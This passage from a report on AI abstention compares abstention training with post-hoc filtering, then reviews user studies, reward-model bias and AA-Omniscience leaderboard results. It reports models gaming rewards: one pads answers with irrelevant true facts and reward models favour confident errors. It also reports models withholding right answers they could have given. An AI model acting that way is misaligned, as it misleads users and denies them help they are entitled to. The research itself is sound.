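| Unchanged model, filtered by semantic entropy | 0% | 84.6% |

Compared with a weak filter, TruthRL appears to have taught the model when to abstain, but that advantage disappears when the filter is good. Its remaining advantage is that the training also made the model better at answering, which ordinary training for accuracy should do as well.

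Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the same models with the two-way reward, 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and then filtered the answers. They call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". The filter was a probe that they trained on the new model's hidden states. The table gives the average risk when each filter answered as many questions as the abstention-trained model on its left:

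| Abstention training | Its own risk | Unchanged model with probe | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, average of three rewards | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS had 8.1 points less risk than R-Tuning, 9.4 less than UCPO and 1.5 less than TruthRL. In this test, training a model with R-Tuning or UCPO worked less well than filtering the unchanged model's answers.

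The result against TruthRL is much closer. TAPS with a probe won 17 of 27 comparisons, but its advantage came from Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. TAPS's risk was 5 points lower than TruthRL's on that model and 0.3 points higher on the other two. These results show that a developer can match TruthRL without training the model to abstain, but not that filtering is generally better.

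Both stages of TAPS contributed. Training for accuracy raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points. When the same filter was applied to the trained and unchanged models, the trained model had lower risk in 81 of 90 comparisons. But training often made Llama's own confidence signals, including token probabilities and semantic entropy, less reliable. The probe remained more reliable because the researchers refitted it after training. A developer who improves a model but keeps the old filter may lose some of the benefit.

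The test gave filtering an advantage it wouldn't have in a real product. To match coverage, the researchers ranked the test answers and released exactly as many as the other method had given, whereas a real product has to fix its threshold before the questions arrive. They also trained each model and probe on questions from the same set as the test questions, so the experiment doesn't show which approach handles unfamiliar questions better.

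A probe can be added to a model trained to abstain, but it can only withhold more answers, not recover those the model never wrote. When the researchers added one to TruthRL's version of Qwen3-8B, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage but did worse at higher coverage.

### Training the filter instead

A developer can also leave the answering model alone and train a second component to judge its answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). They collected four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and marked them automatically. Then they trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters for the same model, to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer was right. They compared this selector with the unchanged model's P(True) score, giving both the same candidate answers and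 recalibrating both on 500 further questions.

On 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. The two thresholds tell rather different stories:

| Threshold | Coverage, P(True) | Risk, P(True) | Coverage, selector | Risk, selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 40.2% | 23.0% | About 41% | 16.2% |
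| 85% | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |

At 65%, coverage is almost equal, so the lower risk comes from better choosing which answers to release. At 85%, where nearly all of the gain in coverage occurs, the P(True) filter released two answers out of 2,000. Fitting a new curve to P(True) with the selector's training labels didn't help, so the benefit came from learning a better score rather than from having more labels.

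The selector did less well on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, where the researchers kept the calibration from TriviaQA. It still beat the P(True) filter on average, but it lost 1.2 points per 100 questions, whereas always abstaining would have scored zero. At the 65% threshold, only 54% of its answers were marked correct. Some of the others were probably correct but worded differently, since the automatic marking required an exact match. One of the researchers reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found 40 correct ones that the marking had rejected. Correcting these reduced the selector's loss on NQ-Open to 0.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and hardly changed the TriviaQA result.

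Terven and colleagues also trained the answering model itself to abstain, using four versions of reinforcement learning. The best gained 0.9 points per 100 questions on TriviaQA, compared with 4.2 for the selector and 2.4 for the P(True) filter. Results varied so much between training runs that no version was clearly better than another. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 65% to 85% reduced coverage by only about two points.

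This is weak evidence against abstention training in general, because the reinforcement learning used 504 questions and the selector used 2,000. The rewards were also 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, the same as RLEC's with b fixed at 1, and He and colleagues' model failed to tell thresholds apart in that setting too. The experiment does show that the selector was easier to train. Each selector took about 40 minutes on one machine, while each reinforcement-learning run took about two hours.

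### Cost, control and scale

A model trained to abstain needs no second step, and its abstentions can be very short. This matters for a product that answers millions of questions, though it saves almost nothing compared with a probe. Terven and colleagues' selector needs one short extra call for each answer, and Zhang and colleagues' version of semantic entropy generated ten more answers to every question. Verify needs no extra calls, but the model has to write out its check each time.

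Filtering gives the developer more control than training does. The developer can change the threshold without retraining, so the same model can serve a quiz game and a pharmacy with different thresholds. With Reinforced Hesitation, each new penalty requires training another model. RLEC narrows this gap because a user can change the threshold in the prompt, but someone still has to measure the accuracy at each setting. A filtering system also keeps the answers it withholds, and can show them to a reviewer or to a user who asks for a best guess.

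Abstention training has an advantage where nobody can run a filter. People who download an open model and use it without other software get only the behavior its developer trained into it. A company that builds on another company's model usually can't use a probe, and has to choose among the more expensive or less accurate checks.

On mathematics, the case for training is stronger than TAPS suggests. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their separate models with a single model that they had trained to state its confidence, whose answers they filtered by that confidence. The two approaches tied with no penalty for errors, and the separate models scored higher with any penalty. Stated confidence is a coarse filter, however. In tests by He and colleagues, RLCR, another method that trains a model to state its confidence, produced only multiples of 10%. Even so, at 30 billion parameters, RLCR with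 an outside threshold had about the same risk as RLEC at the same coverage. RLEC's practical advantage was that it could also reach lower coverage, where risk was lower.

All of these comparisons use models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, and nearly all the tests have short answers that a program or another model can mark. Nobody has compared TAPS with abstention training on a leading commercial model. The results could differ there, because the filter that matched TruthRL's choices of what to withhold was semantic entropy, which misses the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied. A probe detects such errors better, so it is the safer basis for a filter on a stronger model.

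Developers with labelled questions and access to the model's hidden states are better off starting with training for accuracy and filtering the answers with a freshly fitted probe. On average, this did at least as well as the abstention training tested against it, and the threshold stays adjustable. Developers who can't run a filter should train with a method like RLEC and track how often the model still answers questions it is known to get right, because a collapse in that rate won't show up in the average reward.

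## What abstention costs in helpfulness

Filtering and abstention training both cause a model to withhold some right answers. Users may also dislike abstention, checks take time and computing power, and a model that has become more careful with facts may do worse at other tasks.

### Right answers withheld

Counting the right answers lost to abstention requires testing the model twice, once when it answers every question and once when it can abstain. With abstention, at coverage c and risk r, the model answers c × (1 − r) of all questions correctly and c × r incorrectly. Subtracting these shares from those in the first test gives the share of right answers lost and the share of errors avoided. Dividing the right answers lost by the errors avoided gives the break-even penalty. Abstaining raises the total score if λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is higher than this break-even value.

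In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for any response that contradicted nothing in a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" earned as much as a right answer. On PopQA, the original model got 71.2% of the questions wrong, and 22.3% of its answers were right. It must therefore have answered 71.2/(1 − 0.223), or 91.6%, of the questions and got 20.4% of all questions right. The trained model answered 44.8% of the questions, and 40.2% of those answers were right, so it got 18.0% of all questions right.

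These are the results of seven studies, per 1,000 questions:

| Study | Model and questions | Method | Right answers available | Right answers delivered | Errors avoided | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, PopQA | Training with web pages as checker | 204 | 180 | 444 | 0.05 |
| Phalod | Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | Self-check at 80% coverage | 602 | 583 | 181 | 0.10 |
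| Wei and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, four sets of questions | TruthRL | 367 | 310 | 428 | 0.13 |
| Altinisik and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | Verify | 770 | 747 | 120 | 0.19 |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B, MATH | Training with a penalty of 1 | 886 | 876 | 52 | 0.19 |
| Kalai and colleagues | GPT-5, SimpleQA | Asking twice | 490 | 420 | 300 | 0.23 |
| Moon | 12 small models, short factual questions | External threshold of 50% | 474 | About 325 | About 390 | 0.38 |

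Four of the studies publish the shares of right and wrong answers, so their rows need only subtraction. For Wei and Mohamadi, the answers available are those of the same model trained without a reward for abstaining. Phalod's figures come from a risk of 27.1% at 80% coverage, which means that out of 1,000 questions the model answers 800 and gets 583 right (800 × 0.729). For Moon, the right answers available come from the score of a perfect filter. The rest of that row is approximate because it comes from multiplying an average coverage of 46% by an average accuracy of 71%, and it assumes that the models answered everything when told to.

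Comparing two different models doesn't give enough information for a table row. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how much models know about a range of subjects, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a description that matched the subject in 38.8% of cases. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of subjects and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained much more. These figures don't show how many matching descriptions Llama could have given for the subjects it declined.

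Every break-even penalty in the table is below 0.4, so if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right one does good, all seven methods are better than answering everything. The table doesn't show which method is best, because a model that makes more errors has more of them to avoid. On GPQA, where Qwen3-8B did much better before training, the same training by Chen and colleagues lost about 47 right answers and avoided 217 errors, which gives a break-even penalty of 0.21.

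The same method can also make one model lose few correct answers and another lose most of them. When Altinisik and colleagues had models abstain if their sampled answers disagreed, Gemma-2-9B lost only 30 correct answers, but Qwen2.5-3B lost 407 of its 555 to avoid 388 errors. They found that the smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to judge whether their samples agreed, and suggest using a more capable model for this check.

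The net drop in right answers understates the loss. Verify reduced Gemma's right answers by 23 per 1,000 questions. The trained model withheld 45 answers that the original model had got right, but gained about 22 right answers on other questions.

Developers can reduce these losses by penalizing needless abstention during training. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model trained on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model's accuracy on them dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 restored more of that accuracy than a penalty of 0.5, and the model was still good at declining unanswerable questions.

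### How users react

People seem to prefer a wrong answer to no answer, even when they suspect it is wrong. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people in the United States rated an assistant's replies to 18 general questions on topics such as health, law and finance. The assistant answered every question for one group and declined two or four for the others, with or without giving a reason. Half of the answers it gave were false.

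On a five-point scale, participants' satisfaction was about 0.75 points higher with right answers than with false ones, and about 1.5 points higher with false answers than with abstentions, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the right ones. When the assistant declined two questions, giving a short reason, such as having found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with an abstention from 1.23 to 1.91. When it declined four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which may be due to chance.

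But after all 18 questions, the groups gave the assistant similar overall ratings for qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, whether or not it had abstained. Only people with a strong need for definite answers gave higher ratings, by 0.41 points, to the assistant that always answered. They were also worse at telling right answers from false ones, so a developer who lowered the threshold for answering to please them would expose the people most easily misled to more false answers.

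Nahar and colleagues found that people didn't put more faith in an assistant's answers when it sometimes declined to answer. This was reasonable, because the abstentions replaced equal numbers of true and false answers, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group. A good checker would make the remaining answers more accurate, and users might learn to trust them more, but this experiment couldn't test that. Participants also only rated the answers and didn't have to act on them.

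In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 participants worked through eight personal finance problems, choosing an option before seeing the AI's advice and then deciding whether to change it. For some participants, the AI showed "No advice available" on two problems picked at random from the middle four. Everyone got advice on the last two problems, which served as the test.

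Among the 30% who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance of the final advice was 53.3% if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38.2% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4% respectively, a difference that may be due to chance. The self-rated experts seem to have grown tired of constant advice. On problems where their first choice was poor, acceptance fell from 56.7% early on to 41.4% later among those who always received advice, but rose from 60.6% to 67.2% among those whose AI sometimes abstained.

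The AI's advice was always sound, so abstaining could not have improved it. The experts reported about 20% less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained. The researchers attribute the 15-percentage-point effect to this reduction in effort, but they estimate that it accounts for only about 2 of those points.

*Learning from AVA* (2026) reports interviews with users of AVA, an assistant for policy and development research. Their opinions of the reply "I don't know" differed widely. One user called it "half of the answer" they were looking for. Another said that if AVA kept giving that reply, "I'm just going to go and use Google."

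Chat logs show that some users leave after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found near-identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and checked whether the user then sent another message. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and chat log with enough data, a refusal made another message 3 to 17 percentage points less likely. The other six showed no clear effect. These were mostly refusals of risky requests by models that are now old, so they are only a rough guide to how users react when a model abstains for lack of knowledge. Another message isn't always a good sign either, since Kireyev traced the one large positive estimate to users who kept retrying the refused request.

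### What raters and reward models prefer

Users' preferences also affect a model's future replies, because developers train models on them. They first train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies, then use its scores to train the chat model, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. If raters prefer a confident error to "I don't know", the chat model will learn to guess.

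Early evidence came from hedged answers rather than outright abstentions. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used an open reward model to score the opening words of different replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings such as "The answer is" scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of doubt −1.86. The human choices used to train this reward model showed a much weaker bias. Raters chose both doubtful and emphatically certain texts 9% less often than plain ones.

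*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) added random confidence scores to the ends of replies and found that reward models favored high scores, even on replies that human raters had rejected. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, cites later work that found the same bias toward certainty.

More recent models don't reliably prefer abstaining when they should. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested 14 general open models and several specialist reward models on pairs of replies to questions that came with documents. In some pairs, the documents lacked the answer and the better reply was to decline. Overall, the models did only slightly better than chance. Most favored the shorter reply, which helped them on tests of concise writing but not on tests of abstention.

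Training on suitable examples largely corrects this. Franzone and colleagues built pairs of replies to 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, and always marked an abstention as the better reply when the documents lacked the answer. Training on these and similar pairs on general topics improved reward models' choices on legal questions by up to 25.6 percentage points. Training mainly on Victorian law also improved their choices on American housing law by 16.2 points, so what they learned applied beyond Victorian criminal law.

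Chen and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-8B using another language model's ratings of overall quality as the reward. The share of false claims in Qwen's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

### Time and computation

The work a check adds depends on the length of the answer. Suppose a model writes a 400-token biography with 20 claims, and each verification question or short reply takes about 15 tokens.

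| Check | Extra calls to a model | Extra text written | What the user waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or probe | None | None | Almost nothing |
| Self-check | 1 | 1 token | One short call |
| Ten samples | 10, plus comparisons | 4,000 tokens | The comparisons, if the samples run alongside the answer |
| Chain-of-verification | 22 | About 1,000 tokens | Three steps in a row |
| Search on the whole answer | 1, plus a search | A short verdict | A search and one call |
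| Search on each claim | 21, plus 20 searches | 21 short outputs | Splitting the answer, searching, judging |

More computation doesn't always mean a longer wait. Sampling produces the most text, but the samples don't depend on one another, so a company with spare machines can generate them all at once. Chain-of-verification requires a quarter as much text, but the model has to write its questions before it can answer them. Each retry also has to wait for the verdict on the previous attempt.

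Any check on a finished answer adds a delay that the table doesn't include. Chat products usually show text as the model writes it, but a loop has to hold the text back until the check is done. The delay hardly matters for a one-word answer, but a reader waiting for the biography sees a blank screen while the model writes 400 tokens. Checking sentence by sentence lets the reader see the first sentence sooner.

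Much of the work in a search-based check is reading the retrieved passages. The checker that Chen and colleagues used in training checked the whole response against eight passages of 512 tokens, about 4,100 tokens in all. The claim-by-claim method they compared it with reads four passages of 256 tokens for each claim, or about 20,500 tokens for 20 claims. In practice, checking whole responses was two to four times as fast, but a single pass-or-fail verdict doesn't identify which claims to remove.

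Abstentions can also save computation by identifying the questions that need more of it. Mohamadi and colleagues built a cascade that starts with the most cautious version of a model. On logic puzzles, it got 88.1% right with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle.

### Detail and creativity

A model can avoid errors in a long answer by saying less. After the training by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction was in bad claims.

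This result depended on the reward. Another version, rewarded for the share of its claims that the retrieved pages supported, learned to pad its answers with true but irrelevant facts, or to make general statements that are hard to get wrong. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges replies to everyday requests, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, while the version with the all-or-nothing reward scored 53.9. Even the all-or-nothing reward failed when training did too little to keep the model close to the original, because the model then wrote very short answers that said little.

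The model kept its other skills. Across ten benchmarks that included mathematics, coding and following instructions, the all-or-nothing version averaged 62.2, compared with 61.6 for the original, and its largest drop was two points. This is partly because the researchers stopped training if any of these scores fell by more than 10%.

The effect on creative work is smaller and can go either way. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya et al., 2025) tested three ways of reducing hallucination on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters: chain-of-verification, retrieval, and DoLa, which changes how the model picks each token by subtracting an earlier layer's predictions from the final layer's. The models wrote programs under increasing restrictions, and some also wrote stories.

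The study measured originality in programs by the share of techniques that no human solution had used, and in stories by the variety of word sequences. Chain-of-verification mostly raised originality. On programs, the gain was 2–4% for two of the models and up to 12.5% for the smallest Llama model, and on stories it was about 2–8%. DoLa mostly lowered originality, by up to 2.5% on programs and 8% on stories. Retrieval, which the researchers tried only on programs, raised it slightly in some cases and lowered it slightly in others. None of the three methods had much effect on whether the models solved the task within its restrictions.

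Banerjee and colleagues suggest that asking questions about a draft leads a model to consider more alternatives. They also found that activity in the early layers, which DoLa subtracts, was the best predictor of original programs. Both measures count novelty regardless of quality, so an unusual technique counts even if the program fails. The models also revised their work instead of abstaining, so the study is better evidence about checking than about declining to answer. Fiction doesn't need a loop that withholds every story containing an invented event, and such a loop would be useless.

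### A wrong answer or no answer

The value of abstaining depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. Medicine and law are the usual examples, but researchers assume the penalties for wrong answers in these fields rather than measure them. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, which means a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. They also trained models on medical exam questions and found the same trade-off between errors and coverage as in mathematics, but exam scores don't measure harm to patients. Franzone and colleagues likewise built their legal pairs using a rule that abstention is better when the documents lack the answer.

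Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested people on questions chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost never said that they didn't know. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalizing errors made them more careful, but they still suspended judgment far less often than people without AI. If the assistant had declined to answer these questions, they would have done roughly as well as people without AI.

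False confidence can also do lasting damage. *Relying on the Unreliable* describes a game in which players saw an AI's answers to hard questions about capital cities and chose whether to rely on each one or look it up. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up earned nothing. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so always relying on them and always looking them up both scored zero.

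When the AI's expressions of doubt matched its errors, players made the best choice 97% of the time. Other players saw five confidently wrong answers early in the game. In later rounds, after the AI's confidence had become accurate, they made the best choice only 86% of the time. Players who had instead seen five right answers given with needless doubt recovered to 98%. Each version had only 25 players, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth, so the exact figures are uncertain.

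So must abstention make an assistant less helpful? With a fixed set of candidates, a filter can't increase the number of right answers, so if errors are free and an abstention is worthless, the answer is yes. But an abstention is rarely worth exactly nothing. Let u be its value to the user, on the scale where a right answer is worth 1. Answering then pays only if

p > (λ + u)/(1 + λ)

With λ at 3, the threshold is 75% when u is 0. If the user can easily look the answer up, u might be 0.5, which raises the threshold to 87.5%. If the user has no other source and has to act anyway, u might be −0.5, which lowers it to 62.5%.

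In the running example, the loop gives up 60 right answers, avoids 80% of the 400 errors and abstains 380 times. It beats answering everything when

320λ + 380u > 60

If u is 0, the loop is better only when λ is above 0.19, as before. If wrong answers do no harm (λ = 0), the loop is still better as long as u is above 0.16, which holds if one abstention in six leads the user to a right answer with little effort. For stranded users with u at −0.5, λ has to be above 0.78.

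Abstention can even increase the number of right answers when another model takes over. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues' cascade answered 1.4 percentage points more of the problems correctly than the version trained without a penalty did alone, but it used 58% more queries.

Telling the user what to do next should also raise u. One of AVA's users wanted it to behave like a person who doesn't know the answer but can name someone who might, and *KGHaluBench* recommends abstentions that guide users to reliable sources. Models don't do this well by default. According to *Abstain-R1*, Qwen2.5-7B declined 47.2% of unanswerable questions but scored only 2.3% for clarifying what was wrong with them. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the clarification score to 36.7% without making the model decline more often.

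## How often released models decline, and how often they are wrong

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments on small open models. The fullest record for the models people use every day is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that penalizes wrong answers. The company Artificial Analysis runs the test, and its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including business, health, law and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The questions are hard, and at launch only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. In the accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues criticize benchmarks that reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues do.

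### The three numbers

The test marks each response as right, wrong, partly right or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version, reports three numbers for each model:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not right, which include partial answers and abstentions.
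- The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per hundred questions. This is the payoff rule with λ = 1.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are wrong. A model that gets 90% of the questions right, gets 5% wrong and declines 5% has a rate of 50%, because it gives a wrong answer to half of the questions it doesn't get right. To find the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, multiply:

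wrong answers = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

In the running example, the loop releases 540 right answers and 80 wrong ones and withholds 380. Its accuracy is 54%, its net score is 46 and its risk is 12.9%. Its hallucination rate is 80/460, or 17.4%. If the checker withheld 300 right answers instead of 60, the loop would still release 80 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would fall to 80/700, or 11.4%. Because withholding right answers lowers the hallucination rate, the rate means little without the accuracy.

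### The standings in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between the two is its share of wrong answers, 12% of all questions. It fails to get 21% of the questions right, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. (The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

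Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning and Gemini 4 Argon at high reasoning have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. At high reasoning, Carbon has an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Argon's accuracy is ten points lower. The same article gives Claude Opus 5.5 a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which together imply an accuracy of about 65%.

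| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high reasoning | 58% | 4.6% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high reasoning | 48% | 2.1% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. It answers more questions correctly, which leaves fewer to get wrong, although it answers a larger share of those instead of declining. Choosing Opus 5.5 for its lower hallucination rate would mean about five more wrong answers and fourteen fewer right ones per hundred questions.

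The choice between Fable and the two Gemini models depends on λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. Per hundred questions, Fable scores 79 − 12λ, Carbon 58 − 4.6λ and Argon 48 − 2.1λ. Fable scores highest when λ is below about 2.8, Carbon when it is between about 2.8 and 4, and Argon when it is above 4. When λ is above about 23, all three models score below zero, so it would be better to answer nothing. Because of rounding, the point where Carbon overtakes Fable could be anywhere from 2.3 to 3.5.

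These figures compare one point on each model's risk-coverage curve, and a developer can move Fable along its curve with a filter. To match Carbon's results, the filter would have to pass 73% of Fable's right answers and 38% of its wrong ones. On SimpleQA, simply asking GPT-5 each question twice did better, passing about 86% of its right answers and 32% of its wrong ones. A check that good would leave Fable with 68 right answers and 4 wrong ones per hundred questions, better than Carbon on both counts. Fable's errors may be harder to catch than GPT-5's, because the errors a stronger model still makes are more likely to be ones it repeats every time. Still, Fable's 57% is not a good reason for a developer with a decent checker to rule it out.

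### How a very small model scored 1%

MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that could run on a phone, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* standings for September 2026, which used the original questions. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported that this model declined most of the questions and had a net score of −1. A model with that hallucination rate and net score can have answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly, even allowing for rounding.

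A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have beaten it, with a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. At the launch in November 2025, the same program would have ranked fourth on net score, ahead of nearly every leading model.

The slightly larger MiniCPM5-2B is more instructive because it answers some questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempted 29% of the questions, answered 8% of all questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 22%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%, more than twice that of MiniCPM5-2B.

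| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | 22% | About 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 51% | 23% |

GPT-6 Astra and MiniCPM5-2B give almost the same number of wrong answers, but GPT-6 Astra gives nearly eight times as many right ones. When MiniCPM5-2B gives an answer, it is more likely to be wrong than right.

The hallucination rate also affects models' overall rankings. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index, in which AA-Omniscience counts for 15%. Accuracy accounts for 10 percentage points of that weight, and the "non-hallucination" rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate, accounts for the other 5. The index therefore gives models some credit for abstaining, unlike most of the leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues examined.

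But the formula can lower a model's score for a right answer. Suppose that, in every hundred questions, Fable correctly answered one that it currently declines. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.1 points to the index. Its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, subtracting 0.14 points, even though it made no new errors. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer, as in the net score, avoids this problem.

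### A year of change

Later in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The table also lists the leaders from September and from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* standings for April 2026.

| Date | Best net score | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 5 | Grok 4, 39% |
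| Later that month | Gemini 3 Pro, 13 | Gemini 3 Pro, 53% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% |
| December 2026, new questions | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% |

Between November and April, the best net score rose by 20 points, while the highest accuracy rose by only four. Most of the gain in net score came from models giving fewer wrong answers.

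The step from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro shows this most clearly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results for March 2026 give accuracy and hallucination rates for both, from which one can work out the number of answers of each kind:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3,354 | 2,406 | 240 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,315 | 1,339 | 1,346 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 39 fewer right answers and 1,067 fewer wrong ones, so the break-even penalty is about 0.04, lower than for any of the methods in the previous section. The hallucination rate in these results fell by 41 percentage points, from 91% to 50%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a drop of 38 points, probably because it starts from the 88% measured in November.

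OpenAI had made a similar change in 2025. In an earlier run of the SimpleQA comparison described at the start, Kalai and colleagues found that the older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. The break-even penalty is again about 0.04. By AA-Omniscience's definition, the hallucination rate fell from 99% to 33%.

Both steps appear to reduce wrong answers with almost no loss of right ones, but each compares two different models, so the newer one may have withheld right answers without this showing in the totals. The improvement also varies by test. GPT-5 mini gave 19 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than o4-mini on AA-Omniscience at high reasoning effort, compared with 49 fewer on SimpleQA.

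Google's next step lost more right answers for each wrong one it avoided, which is the usual pattern on a risk-coverage curve. On the same questions, Gemini 4 Argon got 50% right and had a hallucination rate of 15%, so it gave wrong answers to 7.5% of the questions. Compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it gave about 5 fewer right answers and about 15 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, for a break-even penalty of 0.35.

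Argon and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same net score, 42 and 43, but Astra got 13 more questions per hundred right and about 11 more wrong. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer instead of 1, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6.

### New questions in October

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that were too easy or already public, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models scored lower on the new version because the easy questions were gone.

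Argon scored higher. Its accuracy slipped from 50% to 48%, but its hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%, so its wrong answers fell from 7.5% of all questions to about 2%. The most likely explanation is that some questions were corrected. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that gives the right one loses a point. Such questions most affect a model that makes few errors of its own, because they account for much of its error count. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%.

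So the old and new results shouldn't be treated as a single trend. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of the old questions right and 24% wrong. In December, Fable 5.2 got 79% of the new ones right and 12% wrong. Since most models scored lower on the new version, the rise in accuracy probably reflects a better model. The corrections may account for part of the fall in wrong answers, perhaps several points if Argon is typical.

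Smaller changes add some noise. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language model that grades the answers. Gemini 3 Pro's published accuracy had already risen from 53% in November to 56% in March. It makes sense to ignore differences of two or three points between results from different months.

Memorized questions don't seem to be a problem. When the new version came out, net scores on the published and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

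### More reasoning, more answers

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users or developers can choose how much of it to allow. The March results include several models at more than one setting:

| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no reasoning | 40.7% | 44.7% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning | 45.7% | 32.5% | 21.8% |
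| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 29.1% | 64.0% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.1, high | 37.6% | 32.0% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 37.7% | 37.7% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 43.8% | 44.8% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
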